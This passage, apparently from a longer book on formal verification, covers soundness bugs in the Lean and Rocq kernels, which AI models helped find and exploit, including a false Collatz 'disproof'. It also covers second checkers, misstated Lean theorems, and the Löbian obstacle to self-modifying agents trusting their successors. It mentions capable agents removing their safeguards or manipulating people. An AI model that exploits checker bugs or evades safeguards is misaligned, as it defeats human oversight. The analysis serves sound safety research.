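A *soundness bug* is a mistake that lets a kernel accept a proof of something false. *Lean4Lean* notes that nobody reported one in the kernel of Lean 3 during its release history. Soundness bugs had appeared periodically in Rocq because its kernel has many interacting features, and Lean's designers wanted something simpler. But when they rewrote the system as Lean 4, they added features to the kernel to make it faster, and these introduced some soundness bugs.

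In 2026, AI models became very good at finding such bugs. In March, people using Claude found seven bugs in Rocq's kernel. In July, Patrick Hulin found a soundness bug in Lean's kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that a malicious program could use the bug to make the kernel accept any theorem. But the program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it could already cheat in cruder ways.

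A more worrying case became public on 25 July, when Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written in Lean with AI help. According to the conjecture, any starting number will eventually reach 1 if you keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. The Lean kernel accepted the disproof. So did a week-old copy of nanoda, the main independent checker for Lean, which Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language.

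The disproof was invalid. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) explains that it relied on two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel should check that every expression has the type its position requires, but it skipped this check for certain arguments in one kind of data-type definition. Nanoda checked those arguments but failed to verify the name of a type in another kind of expression. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the report. Nanoda's bug had been reported and fixed about a week earlier.

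Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped the developers search the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity, and they found more mistakes. The August release notes, *Lean 4.33.0* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), list 12 changes to the kernel. Five of them fix soundness bugs, including Hulin's and Kumar's, and a sixth fixes a possible one. Most of the rest add checks as a precaution. Two of the five bugs also affected users of comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for proofs from untrusted sources, unless they ran an independent checker such as nanoda as well.

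De Moura, Lean's chief architect, emphasises that the Collatz bug was a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's theory. Ordinary users would not have triggered it, because the front end, which translates what people write into a form the kernel can check, performs the check that the kernel was missing. Some people therefore suggested restricting the programs that can bypass the front end. De Moura rejected this because the kernel's safety would then depend on other software, which users would also have to trust.

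Bugs that only a deliberate attack can trigger matter more as AI writes more of the proofs. The Lean Language Reference treats unreviewed AI proofs as malicious, but so far this is a precaution. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to. That is mildly reassuring, although a successful attempt might go unnoticed.

### Small kernels and second checkers

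Lawrence Paulson, who helped to create Isabelle, thinks the kernels of Lean and Rocq do too much. In set theory, or in the simple type theory that Isabelle and HOL Light use, the kernel needs only a few principles, and people build everything else from them by definition and proof. To define a recursive function, for example, they start with a relation with no infinite descending chains and prove by induction along it that the function exists. This is tedious, but it happens outside the kernel, so a mistake cannot introduce a contradiction. Lean and Rocq build data types and recursion into the kernel, and Paulson writes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that several of their soundness bugs have been there. He recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness, while acknowledging that Isabelle has had bugs too.

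This is good advice for a new project, but many of the largest AI-written proofs are already in Lean or Rocq, and translating them would take a lot of work. For those proofs, the practical question is how much assurance a second checker adds.

Paulson doubts that an independent checker adds much. A few days after the Collatz disproof, he wrote that he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported several. Nanoda, an independent checker, caught all the further bugs that Selsam's search had found in the Lean kernel. These cases show that a second checker can reject what the first wrongly accepts, although the bugs came from a deliberate search, so nanoda did not save anyone from a false theorem they already believed.

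How much protection a second checker gives depends on whether the mistakes are accidental. Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts one invalid proof in 10,000. If their errors are independent, both will accept the same invalid proof only once in 100 million cases. But The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warned after the Collatz case that somebody who knows of a bug in each checker can write a single proof that uses both. The two probabilities then no longer multiply. The second checker still makes the attack harder, because the attacker has to find two bugs and fit them into one proof, but it helps less as AI makes bugs easier to find.

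Errors in different checkers can also be linked without an attacker. Lean4lean, another checker, had the same bug as the official kernel because its treatment of data types was translated directly from the kernel's. Public bug reports can also create a link. The disproof appeared soon after someone reported the nanoda bug. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report. Breitner suggested that models strong enough to find the Lean bug had just become available.

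Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that since October, a single command can run a proof through the official kernel and four others. The command also runs a version of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted, because corrupted memory could cause a wrong answer. De Moura warns that external checkers in their current form will not scale to the largest developments. One existing Lean proof is over 50 million lines long, and people have proposed libraries of more than a billion. Proofs of that size are also the ones that most need a second checker, because no one could check them by reading them.

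### The strength of Lean's theory

Lean's theory, if it is consistent, can't prove its own consistency, so the best available result is a proof of relative consistency. Mario Carneiro proved in *Lean's Type Theory* that Lean is consistent if ZFC remains consistent when we add, for every whole number n, an axiom that there are n inaccessible cardinals.

An *inaccessible cardinal* is an uncountable size too large to reach from smaller sets, either by taking all the subsets of a smaller set or by combining a smaller number of smaller sets. The sets built up below such a size satisfy every axiom of ZFC. As Paulson points out in *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (2021), ZFC cannot prove that an inaccessible cardinal exists, because the proof would provide a model of ZFC and so show that ZFC is consistent.

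Lean needs these cardinals because of its *universes*. Every object in Lean has a type, and each type is also an object, so it belongs to a larger type called a universe. Universes form an endless sequence, each belonging to the next. If A and B are types in a universe, so is the type of functions from A to B. An inaccessible cardinal provides a collection of sets with the same property. A single proof involves only finitely many universes, so it needs finitely many inaccessible cardinals, but no fixed number is enough for every proof.

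The consistency proof interprets each type as a set and each object as a member of the set for its type. In Lean, a proposition is also a type, and its proofs are its members. The proposition *False* is interpreted as the empty set. Carneiro showed that every rule of the theory preserves this interpretation, so *False* has no proof, because a proof would be a member of the empty set. "Every object belongs to the set for its type" is an invariant here, just as total ≤ 100 was for the payment controller.

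Bresolin and Mamino proved a closer connection in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (October 2026). Lean proves a statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers exactly when ZFC with the extra cardinals does. (They describe the extension as ZFC plus "there are infinitely many" inaccessible cardinals. This has to mean the list of axioms above, because a single axiom saying that infinitely many exist would prove the list consistent and so be stronger.) Safety theorems are statements of this kind, so anyone who accepts the extended set theory can treat a safety theorem proved in Lean as a theorem of that theory.

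Someone who doubts that inaccessible cardinals exist can still accept some Lean proofs. The argument for the payment controller would work in very weak arithmetic, and large cardinals are involved only because Lean's theory allows them. But a sceptic can't learn from the kernel's approval which axioms of this kind a proof needs. Finding out takes the sort of work logicians do in reverse mathematics, and nobody is likely to do it by hand for millions of lines.

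Carneiro's original theorem also no longer covers all of Lean, because Lean 4 added *nested* data types, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees, and a new rule about when two records are equal. The old proof does not directly apply to the changed theory, although work by Sebastian Ullrich deals with some of the changes. Breitner thought people exaggerated the danger, because the idea behind nested types was plausible and the difficulty was in the bookkeeping. Still, between the Lean 4 rewrite and 2026, people were using a theory for which nobody had a complete consistency proof.

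### When a checker can be verified in its own theory

Paulson argues that verifying a proof assistant's implementation is a separate task from proving its logic consistent, so Gödel's second theorem does not make the verification pointless. For example, one can prove that a checker accepts every valid derivation in some theory T without proving that T is consistent.

We might want to prove that the checker accepts *only* valid derivations in T. This claim is about what a program does with finite strings, and proving it is ordinary software verification. T can often prove it, and so can much weaker theories. Such a proof would have ruled out the mistake behind the Collatz disproof. De Moura says the people verifying lean4lean would have found the shared bug when they reached that part of the code.

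We might also want to prove that the checker never accepts a proof of a contradiction. This implies that T is consistent, since the checker accepts every valid derivation. If T is consistent and has enough arithmetic for Gödel's theorem, a verifying theory that proves this claim, or any other claim that implies T's consistency, must assume something T cannot prove. The verifying theory does not have to be stronger than T in every respect. For example, Gentzen proved PA consistent in a theory that does not prove all of PA's induction axioms.

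MetaRocq, the project to verify Coq (now called Rocq), shows that a proof checker can be verified without proving that its logic is consistent. Its developers used Rocq to verify a checker for Rocq's own logic, but they assumed without proof that every computation allowed by the logic's types eventually ends. They had to assume this because it implies that the logic is consistent, and a consistent logic of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

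HOL Light has an axiom of infinity, which guarantees infinitely many objects. John Harrison used the full HOL Light system to prove that its kernel is sound and consistent without this axiom. To prove the kernel consistent with the axiom included, he had to extend HOL Light with a further axiom that postulates a very large universe of objects. Later projects, including Candle, a version of HOL Light verified down to machine code, state the existence of this universe as an explicit assumption of the theorem instead of adding it as an axiom. Either way, concluding that the logic is consistent requires accepting that the universe exists.

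*HOL in HOL* (Benzmüller and Kirchner, 2026) describes the core of higher-order logic inside Isabelle, which uses a version of the same logic. If the core has no axiom of infinity, Isabelle can prove without further assumptions that it is consistent. The logic has individuals, two truth values, and functions built from these. Without infinity, it has a model with a single individual, in which every type is finite. For example, there are two functions from individuals to truth values and four from truth values to truth values. The rules of the logic preserve truth in this model, and a contradiction is not true in it, so nobody can derive one. Gödel's theorem does not prevent this proof, because the logic without infinity is too weak to contain arithmetic.

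The earlier proof no longer works if we add an axiom saying that some function on the individuals never sends two of them to the same place but still misses at least one. Adding 1 does this on the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, since nothing is sent to 0. No function can do this on a finite collection, because if it never repeats a value, it reaches every member. The axiom therefore has no finite model, and the earlier proof fails. Benzmüller and Kirchner argue that no other proof in plain Isabelle can succeed. With this axiom and an axiom of choice, the logic being verified can reproduce the core of Isabelle's own logic, so Isabelle would be proving itself consistent.

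Plain Isabelle can prove some sets of statements consistent even though they can all hold only if there are infinitely many individuals. One example is the endless list "there is at least one individual", "there are at least two individuals" and so on. A derivation of a contradiction could use only finitely many of these statements, and some finite model satisfies all of those. The stronger assumption becomes necessary when a single statement has no finite model.

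The extra assumption is fairly small. In the model that Benzmüller and Kirchner built, every type fits within finitely many steps above the whole numbers, where each step takes all the subsets of what came before. This requires far less than Lean's inaccessible cardinals do, which is another reason to follow Paulson's advice about HOL Light. Their result certifies only the core of Isabelle's logic, not the whole of Isabelle.

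### Verified checkers for Lean

Two projects have tried to build a verified checker for Lean. Carneiro's lean4lean is written in Lean and can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, although it runs 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel. By August 2026, the work of verifying lean4lean had exposed one soundness bug in the official kernel, but the proof did not yet cover the data types where the Collatz bug had been. In October, de Moura expected the verification to be finished within a few months.

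Breitner tried a quicker approach in July, using a checker that would justify each step in a simple system of set theory as it ran. Every proof it accepted would come with its own justification, so nobody would have to prove anything about the checker in general. The checker handled a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use.

Con-leche, which Breitner made next, has a general proof that every collection of definitions and proofs it accepts has a model in set theory, following Carneiro's interpretation. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the checking algorithm and also addresses the doubts about Lean 4's theory, provided that the set theory is consistent. Con-leche executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel and checks Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

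The official kernel checked con-leche's correctness proof, so a bug in that kernel could have let a faulty proof through. The risk is limited because anyone can run the proof through nanoda or another independent checker, and because an honest attempt at a proof is unlikely to hit an obscure kernel bug by accident. Having con-leche check its own proof would be less convincing, since a broken checker might accept a faulty proof of its own correctness.

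The other gap is that the compiler or runtime con-leche depends on could contain a bug, like the overflow that fuzzing exposed under the verified zlib. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust version called con-ron, and then proved in Lean that con-ron follows the same algorithm. The same bug is unlikely to exist in both languages' compilers and runtimes, so running a proof through both checkers gives good protection against such bugs. But the checkers share one algorithm and one correctness theorem, so if that theorem were stated wrongly, con-ron would have the same problem as con-leche.

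### Whether the theorem is the right one

OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, many of which came with Lean code, made misstated theorems a practical concern. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena Project, a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, sets out four questions to ask about such code, especially if an AI wrote it. *The Footprint Moved*, in which the small website Artificial Wasteland applies the questions to its own proofs, lists them as whether the Lean statement matches the claim in words, whether the code compiles, whether the proof uses only the stated axioms, and whether a second kernel also accepts it.

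The post illustrates the first question with a short piece of Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It says that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then

aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, both sides are 0, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as properly formed, because stating something does not require proving it.

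Nobody could have proved this version, so someone would soon have noticed the mistake. A statement that is true but weaker than the author intended is harder to notice, because it can still be proved. The Xena Project found that of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, about 38, or roughly one in eight, have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that has been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main result, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could have wrongly assumed that its main theorem had been checked.

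Some statements are too long to check with a quick reading. A proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib does not yet contain. The company Axiom announced a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, many of them for the 26 exceptional cases called *sporadic groups*. The Xena Project's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked those definitions.

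The author thinks the best evidence that the classification is stated correctly is that Axiom's system proved it. This makes sense for a theorem that is supposed to give a complete list. If the definition of a sporadic group described the wrong group, the list would probably leave out a real one, and the theorem would be false. The argument is much weaker for a safety specification. A definition of "payment" that leaves out some transfers makes it easier to prove that an agent never overspends, so a successful proof is not evidence that the definition is right.

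The remaining questions are more mechanical but can still be hard to answer. When Anthropic asked the Xena Project's author to examine its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's own computer could not compile the 13 million lines of code. Compiling them took a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Anyone can "prove" a theorem by adding it as a new axiom, so the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* asks whether a proof uses any axioms beyond Lean's standard ones. Lean can print the list of axioms a proof uses, but the list may change even when the proof does not. Artificial Wasteland found that a new release of Lean added the axiom of choice to the lists for eight of Artificial Wasteland's theorems, because Lean had started to use a different proof of a basic fact about equality.

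Artificial Wasteland applied all four questions to its 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, although two files no longer compiled under the latest version of Lean. But thirteen of the site's descriptions of its results claimed more than the files proved.

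## Whether an agent can trust a successor that reasons as it does

Anyone who doubts one proof checker can run the proof through another, but an AI agent replacing itself with a better version may have only its own theory to judge the replacement by. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, for agents that act only when they can prove that an action meets their goal. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, discussed in *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026), is an earlier design of this kind. It rewrites any part of its own code once it has proved that the change is useful.

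Suppose an agent reasons in a theory T, such as PA, and takes an action only if it finds a proof in T that the action is safe, meaning that it never leads to total spending above 100. The agent wants to install a faster successor that follows the same rule. Installing the successor is also an action, so the agent needs a proof that installing it is safe. But a better successor is useful because it will find actions the agent would not have thought of, so the agent can't list those actions and check each one. The agent's trust must therefore come from more abstract reasoning about the successor's properties, which *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) explains as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Vingean principle*.

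The agent does know that the successor will take an action only if T proves it safe. To conclude that the successor's actions are safe, the agent needs one more premise: if T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe. Although most people who use T would readily accept this premise, T cannot prove it in general, because of a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955.

### Löb's theorem

Gödel had studied a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case, a sentence equivalent to its own provability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* describes Löb's surprising answer, which covers far more than Henkin's sentence:

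If T proves "if T proves S, then S", then T proves S.

Write □S for "T proves S". The proof uses three facts about any theory T with enough arithmetic:

- If T proves S, then T proves □S.
- T proves that if □(A → B) and □A, then □B.
- T proves that if □S, then □□S.

Suppose T proves □S → S. Gödel's method gives a sentence L that is equivalent, in T, to □L → S. Then T proves each of the following:

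1. L → (□L → S), from the choice of L.
2. □L → (□□L → □S), by applying the first two facts to line 1.
3. □L → □□L, by the third fact.
4. □L → □S, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □L → S, from line 4 and the assumption that □S → S.
6. L, because line 5 is equivalent to L.
7. □L, from line 6 and the first fact.
8. S, from lines 5 and 7.

If S is 0 = 1, then □S → S means that T is consistent, and Löb's theorem becomes Gödel's second theorem.

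The proof uses only these three facts about provability and the existence of L, so any notion of knowledge or belief with the same properties has the same problem. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics that economists and computer scientists use to model agents' knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can form sentences like L. It proposes two replacements that avoid this.

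### The obstacle

The agent can prove in T that paying out 101 is unsafe. Suppose T also proved "if T proves that paying 101 is safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that paying 101 is safe, contradicting the first proof and making T inconsistent. So if T is consistent, the agent cannot conclude from the successor's rule that the successor won't find a proof that paying 101 is safe and pay it. The agent may be able to verify that the successor's proof checker accepts only valid derivations in T, but this doesn't rule out a valid derivation that paying 101 is safe.

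A similar problem arises even if the second agent only proves theorems. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, imagines an agent whose assistant reports that T proves some action safe. The agent can't act on the report alone. It has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, although it already knows how the check will turn out. If the proof is astronomically long, the agent can't check it.

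One remedy is to change the rule so that it also permits an action when T proves that T proves the action safe. Weaver shows that this leaves gaps. For example, T may prove that, for every number n, it proves A(n), yet not prove that A(n) holds for every n. The simple selector for PA's consistency was one such case.

### Giving each successor a weaker theory

The simplest escape is for the agent to use a stronger theory than its successor. Let T₀ be PA, and let each theory Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the axiom that Tₙ is consistent. An agent that uses T₃ can prove that T₂ is consistent. Since a consistent theory with basic arithmetic proves no false Π1 statements, and "this action never leads to overspending" is a Π1 statement, the agent can conclude that whatever a T₂ successor proves safe is safe. (For other kinds of goals it needs a stronger axiom, that whatever T₂ proves is true.)

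The T₂ successor can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The T₀ agent has only PA and cannot approve another agent that uses PA. An agent that starts with T₁₀₀ can have 100 generations of successors, so if it rewrites itself once a second, the chain of approved successors ends in under two minutes. Each new version can also prove less than the one before, whereas self-improvement is meant to make each version better.

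Starting with a stronger theory only delays the end of the chain. Let T_ω contain the axioms of every Tₙ. An agent that uses T_ω can approve a successor that uses Tₙ for any n it chooses, such as 1000. Each later successor must then use a theory with a smaller n, so the chain can be as long as the first agent chooses, but it has to end.

Alan Turing studied the same theories in the other direction in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939). He asked how much people could prove by repeatedly adding consistency statements, continuing past T_ω to T_ω plus the statement that T_ω is consistent, and so on. He found that every true Π1 statement has a proof only one step beyond T_ω, given a suitable description of T_ω.

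The description is a program that lists the theories that make up T_ω. It lists T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on while checking F for one number after another. If F ever fails, the program instead lists the theory one step beyond T_ω, which assumes that T_ω is consistent. So if F failed, T_ω would prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it would be inconsistent. Since the theory one step beyond T_ω assumes that T_ω is consistent, it can prove that F never fails.

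This does not get around incompleteness, because to know that the program really lists T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, one must already know that F is true. Feferman showed in 1962 that a stronger principle, "if T proves A(n) for each n, then A(n) holds for every n", leads in a similar way to every true statement of arithmetic, but the same difficulty remains.

A mathematician who climbs this sequence adds an assumption at each step and can justify it by their confidence in the theory so far, but a chain of agents going down the sequence can only use up the assumptions its designers put in at the start.

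### Chains that never run out

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also gave two constructions for an endless chain of agents in which each agent can approve the next and none falls below a fixed level of strength. One can build such a chain, though it seems impossible, by referring to a contradiction in set theory that probably doesn't exist.

Number the derivations in ZFC, and let Uₙ be PA plus this axiom: if the first derivation of a contradiction in ZFC is number k, and k is greater than n, then Tₖ₋ₙ is consistent. If ZFC is consistent, there is no such k, and the axiom is true but empty. Uₙ can nevertheless prove that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent. It considers two cases:

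- ZFC is consistent. Then Uₙ₊₁ is consistent too, because ZFC proves all its axioms.
- ZFC has a first contradiction, at number k. Uₙ can check that k is not among the first n derivations, so by its own axiom Tₖ₋ₙ is consistent. Everything in Uₙ₊₁ follows from Tₖ₋ₙ, so Uₙ₊₁ is consistent.

An agent that uses U₀ can therefore approve a successor that uses U₁, which can approve one that uses U₂, and so on without end. In effect, the agents count down from the position of an imaginary contradiction. None of them can prove that the countdown will never reach zero, because that would amount to proving ZFC consistent. (Walsh's theorem that such sequences must end doesn't apply, because it concerns a stronger property than consistency.)

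The tiling paper's other construction, *parametric polymorphism*, represents the remaining trust by an unspecified number κ. According to the discussion of *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, the agent never learns anything about κ, so it can always approve another successor. Weaver calls the tiling paper's constructions clever but nonstandard, and thinks this is probably unavoidable unless somebody changes the problem. The constructions show that the obstacle is not absolute. But it is odd for an agent's trust in its successor to depend on where ZFC would break down if it were inconsistent, and few engineers would accept that as a reason to let a system rewrite itself.

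### Weaver's assertible sentences

Weaver's own proposal adds to the theory a symbol for "A is *assertible*", meaning that there is a perfect rational justification for A. The axioms include "if A, then A is assertible", but not "if A is assertible, then A", because a sentence equivalent to its own unassertibility would then produce a contradiction. For a similar reason, Weaver does not assume that every sentence is either assertible or not.

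The enlarged theory proves that all its theorems, and its own consistency, are assertible. Weaver then changes the agents' rule so that if a proof of A permits an action, a proof that A is assertible also permits it. An agent can now act on its assistant's report without checking the proof. The difference between "T proves A(n) for each n" and "A(n) holds for every n" no longer matters, because both permit the same actions.

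The axioms would all still hold if every sentence were assertible, including 0 = 1, so they don't guarantee that assertible statements are true. Weaver proves that no false statement of arithmetic is provably assertible if the original theory is sound, but the designers have to supply that assumption from outside the theory. The agent does not infer "this is safe" from "it is assertible that this is safe", but it acts as if it had.

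A successor that can act on its own is harder to approve. Weaver introduces numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, ..., each exactly one more than the next. The first agent may act if it can prove that the action makes it assertible that it is assertible, and so on for κ₁ layers, that the goal is achieved. It knows that its successor acts only on a proof with κ₂ layers. Whatever the theory proves is assertible, which adds one layer, so the first agent has κ₂ + 1 = κ₁ layers, as required. Whole numbers can't decrease forever, but no contradiction follows because any one proof mentions only finitely many of the κs. Weaver also suggests the more practical course of not letting the successor act at all.

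### Probabilities in place of proofs

Perhaps an agent could be content with a high probability that its successor is right. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász (2013) took a step in this direction in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes their result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that arithmetic cannot define its own truth. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, organised much of the research on this problem.)

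They considered an assignment of probabilities, P, to sentences that may themselves mention P. Their reflection principle is that

if a < P(S) < b, then P("a < P(S) < b") = 1

so an agent with these beliefs knows its own probabilities to any finite precision, but not exactly. Take a sentence L that is equivalent to "P(L) < 0.5". If P(L) were 0.3, the agent would be certain that P(L) is below 0.5, and so certain of L, which would make P(L) equal to 1. If P(L) were 0.7, the agent would be certain that L is false, and P(L) would be 0. Only 0.5 works, because the agent then can't tell whether P(L) is exactly 0.5 or very slightly less.

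The result shows that such an assignment exists but not how to compute it, a large practical drawback that Yudkowsky acknowledged in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*. *Reflective oracles*, which Benja Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015, are idealised devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same device. They use randomness in a similar way. If a program queries the oracle about its own output and then does the opposite of the answer, the oracle answers at random. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses reflective oracles to model agents that predict a world containing themselves.

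*Logical Induction* (2016) introduced logical inductors, which can at least be computed in principle. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives a shorter account. The inductor's probabilities are prices in a market, where a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true. Each day a theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences, and the prices change. No efficiently computable trading strategy may make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. If the prices repeatedly failed to reflect an easily computed pattern, some trader would exploit it, so the inductor has to learn such patterns, often well before the prover confirms them.

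One might express self-trust as

P_now(S, given that P_later(S) > p) ≥ p

or in words: on learning that it will later give S a probability above p, the reasoner gives S a probability of at least p today. This fails for a sentence equivalent to "P_later(S) < p", since learning that the later probability is above p shows that the sentence is false. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore blur the threshold. If p is 0.8, they might give no weight to cases where the later probability is 0.8 or less, full weight to those above 0.9, and a steadily rising weight in between. With these weights, the inductor comes to expect S to be true, on average, at least about 80% of the time.

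If T is consistent, a logical inductor also learns to assign a high probability to T not producing a contradiction within any time limit that a computer can calculate. But its probability that T will never produce a contradiction converges to a value below 1, because T does not prove its own consistency.

A logical inductor's trust in its own future beliefs is probably the most natural of the partial solutions, since it resembles the confidence that careful people have in their own future judgement. But the guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is, so they do not rule out a disastrous mistake on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the inductor also wastes computing power and does not make decisions.

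### Agents that maximise expected utility

In 2025, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport set out to prove results about agents that do make decisions. An agent's design *tiles* if the agent sees no advantage in changing it. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) discuss tiling alongside the problem facing people who want to build an AI they can trust, and mention a harder version in which the successor is also more intelligent.

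Their agents choose whatever has the highest expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability). They follow *updateless decision theory*, under which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in.

If an agent chooses its entire policy at once, tiling is almost automatic. Any policy that involves self-modification produces the same outward behaviour as some policy that doesn't, so if only behaviour affects the outcome, the agent gains nothing by modifying itself. But we learn little from this about whether an agent can trust its successor, because a single calculation has already settled every later choice.

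Demski and colleagues therefore also consider an agent that chooses one action at a time and doesn't know what it will choose later. Such an agent can fail to coordinate its own choices. Suppose somebody asks it twice to press a red or a green button, and pays $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If the agent expects to choose red the other time, it will choose red now, even though it would earn more by rewriting itself to choose green both times. The theorem has to assume that such coordination problems don't arise. It also allows each self-modification to change only one response.

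Its most questionable assumption is that the agent, before knowing what it will later choose, values that choice at least as highly as the best option. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows the agent's estimate of its later choice to be too low by some amount and shows that a self-modification can then look better by at most that amount. For the agent to tile, the error still has to shrink to zero as it learns.

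These results are early, and Demski and colleagues call them mathematical sketches. Even a complete theorem of this kind would show only that a design is stable, and an agent could keep a bad goal as reliably as a good one.

### Whether real systems need this kind of trust

Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objected that AI had succeeded by moving from logic to statistical learning. Because an agent's proofs about its environment depend on assumed probabilities, Hibbard considered them no more reliable than statistical calculations. Current AI systems do learn statistically, and people replace models without proving that the new ones are safe. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), on self-improving language models, accordingly drops exact self-verification and requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

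Statistical trust is reasonable for a few replacements that people can watch, but less so over many, because a tiny risk at each rewrite adds up to a large one, as with the self-driving car's journeys. Tests can also miss gradual decline. *The Self-Improvement Problem* shows that a system's true performance can fall while it improves on a proxy, even if its goals never change.

Another suggestion is that real agents search only for proofs of limited length, so theorems about unlimited proof may not apply to them. For any one claim, T can prove that if the claim has a proof of at most a million symbols, then it is true. But the obvious way to do so is to check every string up to that length, which would take far too long. Andrew Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem limits when T can avoid this search. Suppose T can show, for all large k, that a proof of at most k symbols would make a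 certain claim about k true. Then for all large k the claim already has such a proof. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) derives this theorem from a weaker assumption about how efficiently T can check proofs. The theorem can also be used to show that if a program cooperates only when it finds a short enough proof that the other program will cooperate, two copies of it will cooperate with each other.

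The most practical solution is to check the successor with something other than the agent's own reasoning. The payment controller already does this for spending, so nobody has to trust the successor's theory as long as no agent can alter the controller.

People can also supply the missing assumption. The agent may well be able to prove in T that its successor acts only on proofs of safety, since that is a fact about the successor's code. It can also prove that if T is consistent, all those actions are safe. It cannot prove that T is consistent, but engineers who rely on proofs in T already assume this. They could therefore add a clause to the agent's rule that lets it install any successor that provably follows the same rule, including this clause. Every generation then follows the rule, and if T is consistent, every generation is safe. The engineers need no further assumption about T.

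A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, a post about Demski's research, favours similar work that assumes a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm, while the AI it produces could still become very powerful. The commenter expects this assumption to make it easier to show that the AI will have desirable properties.

The drawback is that no agent in the chain can adopt a stronger theory or correct a badly written rule, because the clause permits only successors with the same rule. People would have to approve any such change. Demski and colleagues also worry that a highly capable agent may be motivated to remove its safeguards, either directly or by manipulating people, and a fixed rule doesn't remove that motive. The fixed rule seems good enough for systems whose major changes people still review. The Löbian obstacle matters most for an AI that people would leave to redesign itself, including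 the rule it uses to judge its successors.

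## What can be proved about a trained neural network

An agent trying to prove its successor safe today would probably have to reason about a trained neural network. A network is a program that multiplies its inputs by stored numbers (*parameters*), adds up the results, applies a simple function to each sum, and repeats this through many layers. These steps are easy to describe, but the parameters come from training, which usually does nothing to make a proof easy. Tools called *network verifiers* can still prove some facts about the network itself, without relying on a gatekeeper or any other software around it.

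### Robustness and other properties

The property that researchers study most is *local robustness*, which means that small changes to one particular input don't change the network's answer. Suppose a network labels a photograph x as a stop sign. It is robust at x within a distance ε if it gives the same label to every image x′ for which

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

where xᵢ is the ith brightness value in the image. People care about this because attackers can often make a network misread an image by changing it too slightly for anyone to notice. But the property covers only one photograph and its near copies, and it doesn't require the label to be right. A network that calls everything a stop sign is perfectly robust.

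An *input-output property* requires the output to meet some condition for every input in some region. For a network that drives a car, the property might be "if the speed is at least 20 m/s and the obstacle is less than 30 metres away, the output is *brake*". Local robustness is the special case in which the region is a small box around one input.

### Bounds for a two-neuron network

Many networks use the function ReLU(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Here is a network with one input x, two neurons a and b, and an output y:

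a = ReLU(x)

b = ReLU(x + 1)

y = a − b

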